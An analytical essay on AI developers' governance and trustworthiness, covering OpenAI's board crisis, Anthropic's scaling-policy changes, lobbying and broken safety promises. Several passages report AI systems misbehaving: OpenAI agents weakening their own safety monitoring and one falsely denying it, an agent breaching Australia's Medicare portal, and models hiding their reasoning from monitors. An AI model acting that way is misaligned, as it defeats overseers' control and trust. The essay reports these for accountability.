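The directors did not properly explain Altman's dismissal until later. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including the planned release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had reported psychological abuse. According to a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents for the board before the dismissal. If Toner is right, the board could not oversee safety because Altman controlled the information it received.

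Altman's side disputes this account. An internal memo said that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, and Shear denied that a disagreement over safety had caused it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, and the old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. But OpenAI published no full report, and the New Yorker found that WilmerHale had not released a written one, so outsiders cannot check the investigation.

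### Why the board lost

Staff had the most direct power over the board because OpenAI could not operate without them, and 97 percent signed the letter. Probably fewer had independently concluded that Altman was right. Signing had become the safe choice by then, and Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

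Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Instead of having to find new jobs separately, the 745 people, most of OpenAI's staff, could have moved together to a richer company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The board would then have been in charge of a company with few employees.

The board's silence made it easier for both groups to oppose it. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation the board had not backed with examples. Within two days, even Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman. If the directors had published some of Sutskever's evidence on the first day, the staff might have split. The directors had reasons for caution, since publishing the evidence could have exposed the people who supplied it and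 led to a lawsuit. An explanation also would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's offer. Still, it was the one factor the board fully controlled, and by not giving one, the board probably lost whatever support it could have had.

The OpenAI board had complete legal authority, but it needed employees and the public to believe it had used that authority for a good reason. It could not win their support while keeping the reason secret, which is a serious problem for the idea that a body charged with protecting a company's mission can replace public scrutiny.

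Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry that such bodies may do too much, an argument they summarise in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute that followed, then enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did the same when it fired Sam Altman, because it nearly destroyed the business and he returned.

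The evidence comes from only three companies, Fortune (2026) reports, and the third is Anthropic. In both failures, however, the directors took a dramatic step without first building support for it. Fried and Reiter suggest that this risk explains why Anthropic let a large majority of investors fire its trustees, a provision they call a "kill switch". If so, Anthropic reduced the risk of a disastrous intervention but also made it easier for investors to defeat a justified one. Toner and McCauley instead argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate.

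### The plan OpenAI dropped

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares to fund charitable work. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Former employees had also campaigned against the plan, and Musk was suing to stop it.

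This is the clearest case of a mission structure surviving commercial pressure, including SoftBank's funding deadline. But the nonprofit's own board had planned to give up control, and outsiders got the plan changed. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has that kind of power over its structure.

Fortune reports that Fried does not think the final restructuring solved the underlying problem, because investors' interests still conflict with the mission. But the attorneys general got the safety duties in writing and published them, so a future attorney general, journalist or employee can compare OpenAI's conduct with specific promises.

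### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, and argued in his lawsuit that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had paid for. He sued first in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August. Shortly before the trial began in late April 2026, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from the board.

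On May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Statutes of limitations require people to sue within a fixed time after they learn of the harm, or should have learned of it. The case showed how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission by suing, because an organization can change gradually over several years and the deadline may pass before the donor is sure that it has abandoned its purpose.

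The case was more useful as a source of information. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and the lawsuit made years of private messages public. Anyone judging the events of 2023 now has much better evidence than OpenAI's employees had when they signed the letter. But that evidence came two and a half years later, and it emerged because a very rich rival was willing to pay for a trial.

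### Comparing structures with conduct

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. Lévesque found that all three needed enormous amounts of capital and resolved "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Because the companies have quite different legal structures, this suggests that structure doesn't matter a great deal.

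That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos and accepted a dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each decision had a financial cost, though the companies may have expected it to pay off later. But no public evidence shows that the trust or the Foundation's safety committee was responsible for any of these decisions, so they don't show that the structures worked either. Executives who cared about safety or the company's reputation could have made the same choices in a conventional company.

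Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone does not force a company to keep to its mission, fits the record better. Three companies are too few to show that structure has no effect, especially when they compete for the same investors and staff.

*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the institute's summary of the report, predicts that listing will weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but names shareholder activism and securities law as ways to hold companies to their word. Activists at Anthropic cannot win a vote that the founders oppose, but they can use a proposal to make the company answer a question in public, and strong support from the other shareholders would embarrass it. Securities law is probably the stronger tool, because a company can be sued for misleading investors about its trust's independence.

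Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. OpenAI and Anthropic already have one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of Anthropic's committee are Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan has experience with regulated products that can kill people, but neither man is an AI researcher. A legal requirement would help more if it also specified what expertise the committee must have and what it must publish.

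### Decisions nobody sees

Defenders of these structures can reply that dramatic confrontations are the wrong test, because a good board changes decisions before anyone formally proposes them. An executive who expects the directors to ask about an untested safeguard will test it first, or won't bring them the plan at all. Legal protection can have a similar effect, because directors may be more willing to wait if they know that shareholders will struggle to sue them for it. Press releases would show none of this influence, and board minutes would omit most of it.

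This is plausible, and Anthropic's trust may be useful even though it has never publicly overruled anyone. But a useless trust would probably have the same record. Suppose an effective trust would visibly overrule management in one year out of five, and a powerless one never would. An effective trust would then have about a 51 percent chance of going its first three years without doing so, compared with 100 percent for a powerless one. Three quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the trust is powerless rather than effective.

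Mission bodies are known to have changed few decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, who returned five days later. Anthropic's trust has chosen directors, though outsiders could not always tell which ones. Neither body is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development if safety measures were inadequate. The company's earlier framework required the board to consult the trust before such changes, but the public doesn't know whether the trustees agreed, objected or asked for something in return.

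Outsiders could learn much more without seeing any technical secrets. The trust and OpenAI's safety committee could each report every year how many releases and large training runs they reviewed, how long before each decision they received the evidence, and how often they asked for changes. After a delay, perhaps once a model had been on sale for six months, they could describe their main objections and how the company responded. An embedded evaluator could verify these figures. If the trust reviewed 12 releases and received the evidence for ten of them the day before launch, readers would know that it could not have been much of a check.

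As a listed US company, Anthropic must report a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's policies, Anthropic must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director appointed by the trust can therefore make a disagreement public by resigning over it. The rule does not cover the trustees, so one of them could resign over an unsafe release without Anthropic having to say why. OpenAI is a private company, so it has no such duty even for its directors.

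## How far can developers' leaders be taken at their word?

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee publishes what it has asked executives to change, so outsiders rely heavily on the executives' word. A trusted leader can announce that a model is ready, explain briefly and release it the same day, while one who is distrusted has to show more evidence or face resistance from staff, customers, lawmakers and courts. Anthropic evidently thinks a leader's credibility matters to its business, because Nolan found Amodei's reputation among the risk factors in its prospectus.

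Suppose outsiders think a new model is 80 percent likely to be safe enough, and its developer then announces that it is. If the developer would always make this announcement about a safe model but only one time in five about an unsafe one, outsiders should raise their estimate to about 95 percent. If the developer would make it either way, their estimate should stay at 80 percent, and they need other evidence.

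Outsiders can assess an executive's statement without knowing whether it is sincere. They can ask whether it is specific enough to turn out false, whether anyone outside the company can check it, and whether the speaker would face consequences for going back on it. "We take safety seriously" fails all three tests. A promise to publish a document by a certain date is specific and easy to check, though the consequences of breaking it may be very small.

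### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause development and release if they were not ready in time. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, sets out the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, so pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

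Anthropic had faced such a decision two weeks earlier, on February 10, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with the duty to make an "affirmative case" that the company had dealt with the risks. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the threshold just before one of its models would have crossed it. In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which suggests that it wasn't just trying to avoid the work.

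Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote originally let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, and it never clearly defined the safeguards for the higher levels. Williams and Freund say the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct it. People who feel misled therefore have a fair complaint, even if they should have read the footnote.

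In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones and giving its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it because they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They acknowledge that a pause would have been a more convincing warning than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but carries on. The new policy makes Anthropic's decisions easier to understand but harder to predict.

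In December 2025, Anthropic praised California's SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies. The law did not stop the company from later dropping its promise to pause, which was in its voluntary policy and not in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic dropped the promise openly. Like any company, it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in April it added a sentence saying so.

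### What counts as a strong federal law

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026). A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden parts of those state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the June statement. The two conflict only if the draft was not rigorous, and the June statement did not define that term.

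The draft bill was more specific. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Zvi points out that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met that threshold. Many readers of the June statement would presumably not have called such a law rigorous.

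Anthropic's replies are partly convincing. Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company had taken the threshold from California law and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He also noted that the draft would have let a court halt the internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, which Zvi considers a big improvement on earlier rules. Wiblin found that the leaked draft listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those that states would lose, but no operative clause took it away, so states would have kept it.

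According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better and attributed the problem to communication. That is the least convincing reply, because critics had read the text and objected to its terms. Cimino reasonably points out that lawmakers would have negotiated over the draft, but a company that wants strict rules would normally start by asking for more than it expects to get.

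In the passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei said in November that states could pass stricter laws in "most areas". He did not say whether those areas include halting a model, the power critics cared about most. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the revised bill.

### A coalition against one company

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) remarks that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the AI safety advocate Max Tegmark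 and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

There is good evidence for the accusation about self-improving AI. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors in private that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. The company made much the same boast in its public prospectus, which makes the inconsistency easier to prove but also means that Anthropic didn't hide it.

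The statement is less accurate in saying that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, since the company announced the biggest change and explained it at length. "Quietly" better describes an amendment of May 14, 2025. Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic recorded the change on its policy page and called it minor.

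The record on lobbying is mixed. Mint reports the Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, and the leaked draft makes that easier to believe. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and supported a Massachusetts safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. The signatories also say that its rivals are racing towards superintelligence, and they don't claim that any of them is safer. Someone choosing between job offers from two developers needs to know which is more careful, but people who work for neither may reasonably object to both.

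### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years its Superalignment safety team would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute".

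OpenAI's promise to the team sounded precise, but it could mean very different amounts of computing. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year after the announcement. Over four years, the company would do 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times as much computing as in the first year. If the team got a fifth of the original capacity every year, it would receive 0.8 times the first year's computing, or about 5 percent of the four-year total. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, the team would receive about 1.3 percent. OpenAI could have kept its word on either reading and still given most people the wrong idea.

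Outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its chips. The public found out from people who knew the team's situation, six months after the board accused Altman of not being candid with its members. OpenAI could have avoided much of this by reporting the team's share of computing power once a year, which would have revealed very little to competitors.

OpenAI has also revised its rules as its models approached the limits. It was rewriting its safety framework when it slowed the release of Astra in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI explained that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That may be a good reason to rewrite it, but anyone who suspects Anthropic of moving a threshold because a model was close to it should consider whether OpenAI did the same.

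### What Australia learned in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

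At least two months passed between the breach and the notice, far longer than California's 15-day limit, though that limit runs only from the day a developer discovers an incident. Either OpenAI discovered the breach late because it was not watching its agents closely enough, or it knew early and kept the information from the people who most needed it. Meanwhile, OpenAI had told the public about the July break-in at Hugging Face, so its openness about one incident was weak evidence that it had disclosed the others.

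OpenAI's record of publishing such incidents has since improved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Admissions like these are more believable than most corporate statements about safety because they are specific and make the company look bad.

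The nineteen cases don't show how much OpenAI has left out. In September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found further incidents that they said the company knew about but had kept quiet. The Hugging Face attack was also larger and more severe than OpenAI had first reported. The nineteen cases could be nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction, and only someone with access to the company's internal logs could tell which.

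### Google's weapons pledge and xAI's deadline

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* (2025) that companies and countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. A year later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Both companies had made a commitment that they came to see as too burdensome once competition increased.

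xAI made a smaller promise that was easier to check. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline of May 10, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and published the new version on August 20, 102 days late.

| Promise | Was it specific? | Could outsiders check it? | What did dropping or missing it cost? |
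|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | For the next level of capability, mostly; beyond that, no | They could read the policy, but Anthropic judged its own models | Criticism, and the trust of some supporters |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for one team | It gave a number but not a clear way to calculate it | No | Bad press and a worse dispute with its own researchers |
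| Google: no AI for weapons | Fairly, though it left room for other military work | Only where contracts were public | Objections from staff and human rights groups |
| xAI: a revised framework in three months | Yes | Yes, with a calendar | Some critical coverage |

No regulator fined any of these companies for breaking a promise, and no court ordered any of them to keep one. The main penalty was damage to their reputations, which falls hardest on companies that promise the most. Anthropic faced a campaign by Nobel laureates after it weakened a demanding policy, while xAI got far less attention for being late with a modest one. If critics punish only broken promises, developers are safest promising nothing, so critics also need to ask why a company never made a promise that its rivals did.

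### What staff say about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the debate inside the companies, which ranged from keeping future models for internal use to no longer training them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, models in some tests hid how they had reached an answer or gave a misleading explanation to satisfy the people monitoring them, and controlling the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible.

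This is much more alarming than Amodei's statement, six days later, that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". It is closer to what Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September. NPR quotes him as saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

In the replies IBTimes UK quotes, the companies did not dispute that their employees had these fears. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that a model can be dangerous even if only the company's own staff use it, and that it might delay or withhold models at its own expense. IBTimes UK notes that the article included no response from executives to another fear, that they would put profit before safety.

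Two dozen sources are a lot for one news story, but they are a small fraction of the thousands of people the two companies employ, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article therefore shows that serious people inside both companies are frightened, but not how many. An evaluator could find out by asking all technical staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they would release the strongest internal model, and could then publish the percentages.

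Anthropic's own documents support part of the staff account. Nolan found that the company had told investors in October that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", and that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic also publicly described an unreleased model that staff used "heavily" and that the company had no plans to sell.

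On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company and its worried employees therefore seem to agree on many of the facts, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should still be training more capable models.

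### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspect that executives exaggerate the danger because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said the warnings could help the companies win political influence and appeal to investors before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from present dangers such as military use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls Anthropic's reputation a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself.

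techtrenches.dev makes the case from the calendar. Amodei published his September essay ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay 11 days after its shares began trading. The blog says that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events. Between September 12 and November 30, it released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, published and amended its prospectus, set a price range and listed its shares. Of the 80 days in that period, 75 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had a 94 percent chance of fitting the pattern.

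What a company gives up is better evidence of its sincerity than its timing. In 2019, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, but it had no products to sell then, so it lost little by giving the warning. The Decoder quotes an engineer who said at the time that the precaution achieved little because others could easily replicate the work. Anthropic gave up far more by withholding Claude Mythos for about four months. Its dispute with the Pentagon was also expensive, and it warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

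A company might still accept such costs as a form of advertising. Its conduct when it isn't seeking attention is more revealing, and Anthropic's record there is inconsistent. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress against a measure to stop states from regulating AI, which angered White House officials. Anthropic did not advertise the campaign and declined to comment when Semafor asked about it. In the leaked draft of 2026, by contrast, the company's private position was weaker than its public one.

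The Massachusetts bill doesn't fit well with Sacks's suspicion that the largest developers want rules that shut out competitors. OpenAI, also a large developer, opposed the AI language that Anthropic supported. If such rules mainly protected the largest developers, both companies should have welcomed them.

A warning can be both sincere and profitable. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and he may believe this while knowing that saying it helps his company recruit. Investors and voters can judge whether the danger is real without settling his motives, but they need evidence that outsiders can examine.

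### What distrust costs a developer

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55 percent among AI experts, so ignorance of the technology is not the main explanation for the public's distrust. Sixty-two percent of adults also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, which helps explain the appeal of independent evaluators.

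In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and neither asked about particular executives. They are therefore better evidence of how much goodwill the industry had beforehand than of how much it lost through any one scandal.

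Lost trust has already led to political demands. Two days after Coxon announced his resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that it had given new momentum to a Senate bill on AI safety. After the Axios article in November, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

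These demands would affect a developer's speed very differently. Letting employees testify would take a few people away from their work for a few days, while a lawsuit could slow the developer much more. Zvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they are aligned. If the court agreed, OpenAI could lose more time than in both of its 2026 training pauses, and a judge would decide when it could start again.

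A developer can reduce that risk by making checkable claims before anyone forces it to. When Anthropic last delayed a training run, no outsider saw the planned start date in advance. Next time, it could give an evaluator the date beforehand and let the evaluator announce afterwards whether the company had waited. This would add almost nothing to the delay, and rivals would not have to learn the date until it had passed.
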